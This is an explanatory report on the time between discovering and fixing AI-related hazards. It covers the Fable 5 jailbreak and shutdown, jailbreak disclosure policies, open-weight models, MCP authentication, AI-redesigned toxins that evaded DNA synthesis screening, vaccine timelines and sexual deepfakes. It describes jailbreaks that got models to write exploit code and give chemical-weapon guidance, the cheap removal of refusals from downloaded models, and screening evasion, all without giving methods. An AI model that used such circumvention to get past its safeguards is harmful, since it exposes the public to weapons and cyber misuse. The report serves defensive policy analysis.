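An expert who needs hours to find a jailbreak can probably keep ahead of a developer that needs days to repair one. Such safeguards mainly keep out people with less skill or patience. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

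### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Few developers publish both the date a jailbreak was reported and the date it was fixed. The best-documented case from 2025 and 2026 is Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 but much stronger filters. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the findings with US officials on 11 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026).

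The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

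The repair may have taken much less than 19 days, since that period also includes the government's review and Anthropic did not say when the filter was ready. Anyone who knew the technique could use it on the public model for only about three days, from the release to the shutdown. Switching the model off ended the exposure immediately but also stopped all legitimate use.

Little harm seems likely in those three days, because Anthropic found that all the models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company has an interest in that finding, but it also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The new filter's lasting drawback is that it blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety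 margin by setting its filters to block many requests that were probably benign.

Disagreement over what counts as a serious jailbreak can also slow repairs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that another person claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it has set no time limit for doing so.

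### Reports that go unanswered

A developer cannot repair a jailbreak it has not heard about, and many developers make flaws difficult to report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, though xAI directed people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests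 models for several developers, has better contacts, but writes that companies still dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to act.

Confidentiality agreements also hide repair times. Both companies require them in their reward programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", so a participant who knows both dates may not publish them without permission. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it, but that reason mostly disappears after the repair. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel for cyberattack jailbreaks that requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish at a time agreed with the company.

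Some people want to use jailbreaks for violence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. But as long as developers keep repair times secret, outsiders cannot work out how much harm jailbreaks cause between being reported and being fixed.

### Downloaded models

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a safer version, but that doesn't change the copies people already have. Unlike the owner of an unpatched web server, who wants the patch, someone who keeps a model for harmful purposes has good reason to refuse the update, so it may not be adopted by any of the users who pose the greatest risk.

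The filters described above do not help much with downloadable models, because they run on the developer's computers. A person who runs the model at home can leave them out and, as the UK AI Security Institute also found, cheaply remove the model's own refusals. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the provider's terms of service and usage records do not cover these copies either, so nobody is watching for misuse. The paper also cites Meta's March 2025 report that downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion. Even if only a tiny fraction of those copies are still in use, Meta cannot find them all or recall them.

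Any safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be in place before release. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute describes early evidence that this can work without losing useful abilities, but it is not clear how precisely they can do it.

Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on hosted models can hold back a hazard. In late 2025, the Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a capability behind a strong filter today could be available in an unfiltered open model in less than a year. The Institute still considers the filters worthwhile because the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

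### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting models to other software creates hazards that a model's developer cannot repair alone. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools such as email, databases and company files. The first version had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting and what they were allowed to do, so the people who built each connection had to add their own checks or do without. A revision dated 26 March 2025, about four months after the release, added a standard method.

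The missing checks probably mattered little at first, when most MCP servers ran on the user's own computer. They matter more for a server that other people can reach over the internet, because a stranger who connects may be able to read files or use tools through it.

The revision finished the development stage, but its checks are optional and have no effect until each operator builds them into its own server. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public MCP servers and argue that newer protections for MCP depend on cooperation between organisations that current arrangements do not provide.

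## DNA synthesis screening after AI-redesigned toxins

Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, but AI can now redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles the listed one. Two Microsoft researchers discovered this weakness in October 2023, and the makers of screening software had a fix within about 14 months. Governments have taken far longer to require suppliers to screen at all.

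### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually buys the DNA that encodes it. The customer sends the sequence to a supplier, which mails the DNA within days. Someone could use the same service to get a toxin gene or parts of a virus without access to the natural source. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York built a working poliovirus entirely from synthetic material, and suppliers began to take the danger more seriously. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace what followed in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

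Screening software compares the ordered DNA with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. A cell reads DNA's chemical letters, called nucleotides, three at a time. Each triplet stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so many DNA sequences encode the same protein. The software therefore also translates the ordered DNA into amino acids and compares the result with known proteins. It tries six translations, because a cell could start reading at any of three positions on either strand.

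Under US guidance from 2010, a DNA order needs follow-up if its closest match is a regulated organism or toxin. A human expert then approves the order, refuses it or asks the customer for more information. Suppliers also check who the customer is, since a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

The expert's time is expensive, and its share of the total cost has grown as DNA has become cheaper. In 2009, two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Within months, they withdrew the proposal after criticism.

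### Rewriting a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, on average about 300 of them, drawn from 20 kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Quite different chains can fold into nearly the same shape.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, one of the two Microsoft researchers, compares protein design tools to image generators. Someone who asks for a cartoon of a dog playing fetch gets a new picture of a familiar subject. Given a protein's shape, a design tool proposes new amino acid chains that should fold into it. Such a chain may do the same job as the natural protein but share little of its sequence. Translating the DNA no longer helps the screener, because the amino acid sequence is different too.

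Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, used freely available tools to generate thousands of versions of ricin, a plant toxin. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening software, which flagged almost none of them. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that four companies took part in this first test, but Horvitz names only these two in his account.

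### Before and after the patch

The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, covered 72 dangerous proteins and, as heise online's *Study* reports, more than 75,000 AI-designed variants. The researchers ran these through four commercial screening tools, worked with the tools' makers on updates, and repeated the test.

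Before the updates, the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins. Afterwards, they flagged an average of about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work like the original. A variant counted as likely to work if software predicted that it would fold into much the same shape as the original.

The test was run entirely on computers, and nobody made the toxins. A protein's predicted shape is only a rough guide to what it does, so the study does not show that any variant was harmful. In a separate laboratory study, researchers redesigned harmless proteins and found evidence that current AI tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works and differs enough to escape the updated software. This finding does not show that the software was safe before the update.

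The 3 percent failure rate in DNA screening is less useful to an attacker than a similar rate in a chatbot filter, because every DNA order costs money and leaves a record. The attacker would also have to test the variants in a laboratory to find out which ones worked.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) next tested whether the patched tools could recognise a redesigned protein from short pieces of its DNA. They cut 5,505 dangerous sequences, most of them redesigned, into pieces of up to 200 nucleotides. Two of the four tools still worked well on pieces of 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, although newer versions of both did better.

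The researchers scored each tool on a scale where 1 means every decision was right and 0 means the decisions were no better than chance. On 50-nucleotide pieces, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. If half the sequences in a test are dangerous, a tool that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.8, while one that catches 75 percent and wrongly flags 25 percent scores 0.5. The difference matters a great deal to suppliers because almost all real orders are harmless and each false alarm takes an expert's time.

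This test probably overstates how well the tools work, because it included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study. That excluded most of the sequences that had been missed.

All four tools still depend on some resemblance to a known protein. Wittmann and his co-authors expect them to fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins with almost no such resemblance. In July 2026, they thought current models were largely unable to do this. The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper from May 2026, proposes starting with toxins, which it describes as the easiest case. The US National Academies concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Sixteen years later, no screening tool based on function was ready for use.

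### Two years from test to publication

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann test the ricin variants and write an internal report, dated 27 October |
| From late 2023 | They share the finding in confidence with government contacts and screening companies, which develop patches |
| December 2024 | A public preprint describes the process and results |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |
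| July 2026 | The test on short pieces appears |

Horvitz gives the date of the internal report on the study's web page, *The Paraphrase Project*. The preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, puts an upper limit of about 14 months on the time that detection and development took after the first test. The full lag is longer, because the design tools were already public when Horvitz thought of trying them on toxins.

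The date deployment ended is harder to establish. Horvitz said in October 2025 that organisations around the world had received the patches, but that does not show how many suppliers had switched them on. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group that sets common screening standards, has more than 40 members in ten countries, but many suppliers do not belong to it.

### Why the secret could hold

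Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how to handle the discovery. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they recommended the approach of computer emergency response teams, which tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The researchers also borrowed the term "zero-day", though Microsoft concedes that it doesn't fit perfectly, because the researchers were looking for a weakness before anyone exploited it.

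They still had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening tools, argued that it made little sense to keep the secret from people who could repeat the experiment within hours. But Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the White House's National Security Council, advised against distributing the first paper when Horvitz showed it to him, according to The Tech.

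This weakness in screening was easier to keep secret than a software flaw under embargo, because only a few companies had to repair their tools. The updated software also runs at the supplier or its screening company, so customers never receive a copy to compare with the old one. Anyone who learned of the weakness would still need to buy the DNA, produce the protein and find a way to use it, all of which take skill.

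The secrecy was still fragile, because the AI tools were public and an expert could have had the same idea. Suppliers might not have noticed if an attacker had used it, since an order that passes screening looks like any other. The lack of known misuse is therefore only weak evidence that nobody tried.

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, though the vagueness was partly deliberate. The journal eventually agreed to its first system of tiered access. Researchers who want the sensitive material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, and how much they receive depends on who they are. IBBIS also controls the data from the 2026 test. Controlled access lets the findings circulate without giving everyone a ready-made set of test cases, but it slows independent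 checking.

### From voluntary guidance to a requirement

The idea of requiring screening is much older than AI-redesigned toxins. In the summer of 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December, a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and said that federally funded scientists should have to buy from suppliers that met them.

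The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it would be easier to update than a law, but the update took 13 years. The health department published the guidance in October 2010, began a review in 2018, let it lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in October 2023. The new version lowered the minimum sequence length that suppliers should be able to screen from 200 nucleotides to 50. It also covered RNA and benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

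The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its rules. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, but by then the Trump administration had withdrawn the executive order behind it. On 5 May, a new order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

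The replacement took 18 months. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, and staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describe it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

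The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation and nearly three years after the preprint on the AI patches. The 2024 framework would have required screening at 50 nucleotides from October 2026, so the change of policy delayed that requirement by about a year. The new rules are stricter, however. The old framework let suppliers declare their own compliance, while NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. Benchtop machines must also not run any job that approved software has not authorised.

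| | Main measure | Who has to follow it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and suppliers that want to sell to them | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published, with no penalties |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |

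According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), the EU proposal is the broadest of the three and allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. But even after adoption, it will take time to come into force. China and India, both large markets, have no national screening policy.

US screening rules still do not cover privately funded laboratories. These laboratories carry out an estimated 25 percent of the country's research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them, and NTI wants the final law to also have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

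*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could still divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would limit the harm if screening failed.

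### How many suppliers screen

IBBIS knows of more than 700 suppliers of synthetic DNA worldwide but could publicly identify screening at only 69, fewer than 10 percent. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites this count and attributes the low figure mostly to missing national rules, cost and uncertainty about what to do. Suppliers that skip screening can also charge less and deliver faster.

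Suppliers probably screen much more than 10 percent of orders. The largest companies, including China's BGI, belong to the consortium and say they screen, and some smaller suppliers may screen without advertising it. But the screening of ordinary customers' orders is a poor measure of protection, because someone with a dangerous order can look for a supplier that does not screen. That person would not need an AI-redesigned toxin, since such a supplier would not catch the natural sequence either.

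Screening can also fail where it exists. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which an invented organisation without a laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent pieces that could have been used to reconstruct it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. The test required no AI and exposed weaknesses in how suppliers check customers and divided orders. The patches for redesigned proteins do not address these weaknesses.

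Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to spread abroad because the United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They estimate that a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The November policy affects fewer orders because it covers only federally funded buyers, and a supplier could in principle screen only those buyers' orders.

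*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the non-profit Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order.

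Suppose a buyer then tries three suppliers at random. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one fails to catch the order, but a 98 percent chance that at least one catches it. The buyer's success therefore depends heavily on what a supplier does after catching the order. If the supplier only refuses it, the buyer can go elsewhere, but a quick report may let the police act before the buyer can use the DNA. The new American policy requires suppliers to report such attempts to federal authorities, which could make even incomplete screening coverage more useful. A buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen would avoid detection altogether, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

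## Vaccines and the 100-day target

DNA screening is meant to keep dangerous pathogens away from people who would misuse them. If it fails, or if a pathogen comes from nature, a vaccine is often the most effective countermeasure, but developing and distributing one takes time. For COVID-19, the best-measured example, designing a vaccine took days, the trials took most of a year, and distribution took even longer in much of the world.

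### COVID-19, stage by stage

Scientists published the full genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The genome contains the instructions for the virus's surface protein, which a vaccine teaches the body to recognise, so developers could start work without a sample of the virus. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

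| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | The genome becomes public | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna settles its design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer begin large efficacy trials | 198 |
| 2 December 2020 | The UK authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | The first patient outside a trial receives it | 332 |
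| 31 December 2021 | More than 90 countries are still below 40 percent coverage | 720 |

Design took less than 1 percent of the 332 days before the first dose given outside a trial. Trials took most of the rest. Early trials check safety and dosage in small groups. An efficacy trial then gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers have to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the two groups. Only six days passed between the UK's authorisation and the first dose because Pfizer had started manufacturing before it knew whether the vaccine worked.

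COVID-19 vaccine coverage grew very unevenly during 2021. The UK, Israel and Singapore vaccinated enough people that year to start lifting restrictions. But by the end of the year, more than 40 countries had not reached 20 percent coverage, according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024).

The vaccines still prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million if deaths that countries did not record as COVID-19 are included (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* adds that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached 40 percent coverage by the end of 2021. That number is probably low because countries could meet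 the deadline with doses given in December, too late for people who had died in that spring's wave.

### Why a delay costs more while infections are doubling

In the earlier example of a company's servers, the daily number of break-ins per exposed server stayed constant. Infectious diseases behave differently because each infected person can infect others.

Suppose 100 people a day are catching a disease, and a vaccine will stop all transmission on the day it arrives. Real vaccines work more gradually, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. The table shows how many extra infections result if the vaccine arrives a week late.

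| Planned arrival | Extra infections if daily cases stay level | Extra infections if daily cases double every week |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 700 | 1,010 |
| In 4 weeks | 700 | 16,200 |
| In 8 weeks | 700 | 258,500 |

The top right figure is more than 700 because daily cases rise from 100 to 200 during the week. When cases double every week, each week adds about as many infections as all the previous weeks combined, so a delay of one doubling time doubles the final total.

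A week saved at any stage makes the vaccine available a week earlier. Detecting an outbreak a week earlier therefore helps at least as much as finishing a trial a week earlier, and it also lets doctors start isolating patients sooner.

Cases cannot keep doubling for long, because people become more careful, governments act, or too few people are left to infect. Once daily cases are falling, each further week of delay does less harm than the one before.

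### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, CEPI proposed that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, less than a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. The G7 and G20 supported this goal, known as the 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress towards it.

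The target leaves no time for efficacy trials like those of 2020, which began 128 days before the UK authorised a vaccine. Regulators would have to rely on other evidence, such as the immune response in a small trial and the safety record of similar vaccines. They already do this for updated vaccines, and Moderna's omicron update took nine weeks to win approval. This is riskier for a new virus, because nobody yet knows what immune response is enough to protect people.

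Most of the work therefore has to happen before the outbreak. Researchers need to have studied related viruses to know which protein to target. Developers need what CEPI calls a "warm-ready" platform, a tested carrier for the genetic instructions of any new virus, and a manufacturer that already knows how to make it. The Serum Institute of India produced one such vaccine for trials within two weeks of receiving the materials.

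Laboratories also need tests and blood samples from survivors to judge whether a vaccine provokes the right immune response. A researcher at the Uganda Virus Research Institute told CEPI that, without these preparations, the team would have been "just observing". Samples existed in 2026, but missing cross-border agreements and transport problems delayed their use.

According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Spending on research into tests, treatments and vaccines had fallen before the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France made further cuts in 2025. The US government closed both Project NextGen, its programme for better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs. Treatments are the weakest area, with few candidates getting past early development.

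### What a 100-day vaccine would have changed

Barnsley and colleagues estimated the value of the target by rerunning the COVID-19 pandemic in a mathematical model. The model sorts each country's people into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and calculates how many move between them over time. For each of 180 countries, the researchers adjusted the rate of transmission until the model matched the country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). They left out China because the pandemic started there and its large population would have dominated the results.

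One scenario starts every country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier than it actually began, which moves the world's first dose to 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome became public. In a more ambitious scenario, every country starts on that day without supply shortages and reaches 40 percent coverage within a year.

The table gives the deaths prevented by the end of 2021, in millions, beyond those the real vaccines prevented. The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals.

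| Restrictions such as lockdowns and school closures | 100-day vaccine alone | With more manufacturing and stronger health systems |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in reality | 8.33 (7.70–8.68) | 11.01 (10.60–11.49) |
| Lifted gradually after vaccination, schools first | 7.12 (6.08–7.87) | 10.30 (8.08–10.83) |
| Lifted within two months of reaching a vaccination target | 5.76 (4.91–6.81) | 9.20 (7.58–10.49) |

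The figure of 8.33 million is 57 percent of the world's excess deaths in that period. That figure is probably too optimistic, because governments with a vaccine would have reopened sooner. In the bottom row, the vaccine alone prevents 2.6 million fewer deaths than in the top row, but countries spend an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. In all three rows, governments are assumed to keep restrictions until vaccination is well under way. Without those restrictions, many more people would have caught the virus before their first dose.

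Extra manufacturing and better health systems prevent another 2.7 million deaths in the top row and 3.4 million in the bottom row. They matter more when countries reopen quickly, since fewer people are then still unvaccinated.

Lower-middle-income countries would have avoided the most deaths, 4.8 million, because many of them had vaccinated few people before the delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries would have avoided 1.33 million. Barnsley and colleagues put the total benefit at $14.35 trillion. More than half of that goes to high-income countries because the method assigns a higher monetary value to lives there.

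The credible intervals cover only uncertainty in the model's inputs. The main scenario assumes that a vaccine as good as the real ones would have been ready in April 2020 and that factories could have supplied it as fast as they did a year later. Earlier vaccination might also have changed which variants evolved, or made people less careful. CEPI, which launched the 100 Days Mission, funded the study, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

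### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

Less than four months after the IPPS report, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. The outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The first known patient falls ill | −23 |
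| 5 May | The World Health Organization (WHO) receives an alert | −12 |
| 15 May | A laboratory confirms the virus | −2 |
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency | 0 |
| About 24 July | The first volunteer receives a Bundibugyo vaccine in a safety trial | 68 |
| 25 August | The 100-day target passes without an approved vaccine | 100 |
| 23 October | An efficacy trial begins with an older Ebola vaccine | 159 |
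| 30 November | The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo enters that trial | 197 |

Detection took three weeks. WHO (2026) reports that a local laboratory first checked 20 samples with a standard Ebola test and got negative results. By the time a laboratory in the capital identified the virus, health workers had recorded 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. The official 100 days do not include these weeks, although they were among the most valuable for stopping the outbreak.

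Detection had still improved. Lurie and Kelland write in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026) that the emergency declaration came 12 days after the first report to WHO, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016.

Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, so a vaccine could have been much further along. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that researchers concentrated on the more common Zaire type because Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* reports that no Bundibugyo vaccine was then available in a form suitable for human trials.

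Making doses was not the main obstacle after that. By the end of November, the Serum Institute had produced about 620,000 doses of the University of Oxford's vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The longest delay was the gap of about 129 days between the start of the first safety trial and the start of the efficacy trial. For Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine, built on the same platform, that gap was about five weeks in 2020.

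It is unclear how much of the difference was avoidable. Fighting in eastern DRC makes it hard to trace patients' contacts, whom this trial vaccinates. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, wrote in August that the vaccine programme still needed $128 million and that late-stage trials would be delayed without it. WHO's experts recommended the Oxford vaccine for the efficacy trial only in early November, after reviewing the first results in people.

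Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against the Zaire type, was available from the start, but nobody knew whether it worked against Bundibugyo. According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026), WHO's advisers put it forward for a large trial only on 31 July, reversing their May position after new data suggested that it might offer some protection. An earlier trial could have saved lives if Ervebo works, but waiting for better evidence did little harm if it doesn't.

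Confirmed case counts show how the harm from delay changed. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports a rise from 33 to 105 cases in about six days in May. WHO counted 550 by 7 June, though part of the early increase came from more testing. After that, confirmed cases rose at a steady average of about 68 a day. This average is based on totals of about 7,200 on 13 September in CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), 9,704 on 20 October in Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026), and 12,366 on 29 November in Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

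The rate may have been this constant partly because laboratories could process only so many samples. If the figures are roughly right, each week of delay in the autumn coincided with about 470 new cases and 240 deaths, whereas a week saved in May would have set the whole epidemic back by at least one doubling.

A vaccine on day 100 would not have prevented all the later deaths, which brought the total to 6,082 by 29 November. Lurie and Kelland write that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective rollout. Health workers have to find each patient's contacts before they can vaccinate them.

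### What AI can speed up

AI can help design vaccines, but design was already fast. If Moderna had designed its COVID-19 vaccine instantly, the first dose would have come less than two days sooner.

AI may save more time before an outbreak. For example, it could help researchers choose target proteins for whole families of viruses, including rare ones like Bundibugyo that attract little funding. IPPS also reports that AI is improving disease surveillance and the search for existing drugs that work against new diseases. An existing drug has already passed basic safety trials, so finding one could save months.

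The slow stages of 2020 and 2026 are harder to shorten with software. A vaccinated person needs weeks to develop an immune response, and an efficacy trial needs enough infections to give a clear result. Forecasts can help by showing where those infections are likely, and CEPI is spending $3.9 million on modelling the Bundibugyo outbreak partly for that purpose. But forecasts cannot prevent the delays that occur when a border agency holds blood samples or a frightened family won't name its contacts.

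IPPS warns that AI tools for designing biological molecules could also make it easier to create new or modified pathogens. So far, this has not been observed to cause an outbreak. AI had no known role in the spread of COVID-19 or Bundibugyo. The redesigned toxins that passed DNA screening existed only on computers, and toxins do not spread from person to person.

A long lag would be more dangerous with an engineered pathogen than with a natural one. If someone released the pathogen in eight cities at once, the outbreak would start three doublings ahead of one that began in a single city. If cases doubled every week, defenders would have three fewer weeks to respond. The pathogen might also differ enough from known viruses that existing research and vaccines would be of little use.

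### Protection before anyone knows the pathogen

Some countermeasures work against any pathogen that spreads in a certain way, so people can use them before a laboratory has identified it. An N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of fine particles in standard tests, whichever virus they carry. Ventilation and air filters reduce the number of airborne particles in a room. Schools and hospitals can install both years in advance, so some protection is in place on the first day of an outbreak.

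Even partial protection can prevent many infections while an outbreak is doubling. Suppose masks and cleaner air lengthen the doubling time from 7 days to 14. If nothing else changes, there will be about 140 times fewer new infections on day 100, when a vaccine might arrive. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the faster outbreak would probably slow down by itself before then. Masks also protect people less in daily life than in laboratory tests, since many people wear them loosely or not at all.

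These measures have to match the way the disease spreads. Cleaner air would do little against Bundibugyo, which spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of patients and the dead. WHO's recommended measures include protective equipment, isolation of patients, contact tracing and safe burials. None of these requires a vaccine, and gloves and gowns can protect staff even before a diagnosis. At the general hospital in Mongbwalu, where WHO believes the outbreak began, four health workers died within four days, before any laboratory had identified the virus. WHO attributes their infections to serious failures in the hospital's basic precautions.

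## Sexual deepfakes, platform removal and the law

A website can delete an image in seconds. But US federal law did not require platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent until 19 May 2026, more than eight years after AI-generated ones began to spread. In the best-documented cases, platforms could have acted quickly but had little legal reason to.

### From Reddit to the Take It Down Act

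A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. In late 2017, users of the discussion site Reddit began to share sexual videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous women. Reddit banned these communities in February 2018. MrDeepfakes, a major website for such videos, stayed open until May 2025, according to news reports cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) suggests that closing one site may not reduce the supply for long.

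The tools also became much easier to get. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and nobody can recall those copies. Of more than 2,000 models examined in detail, 96 percent targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers.

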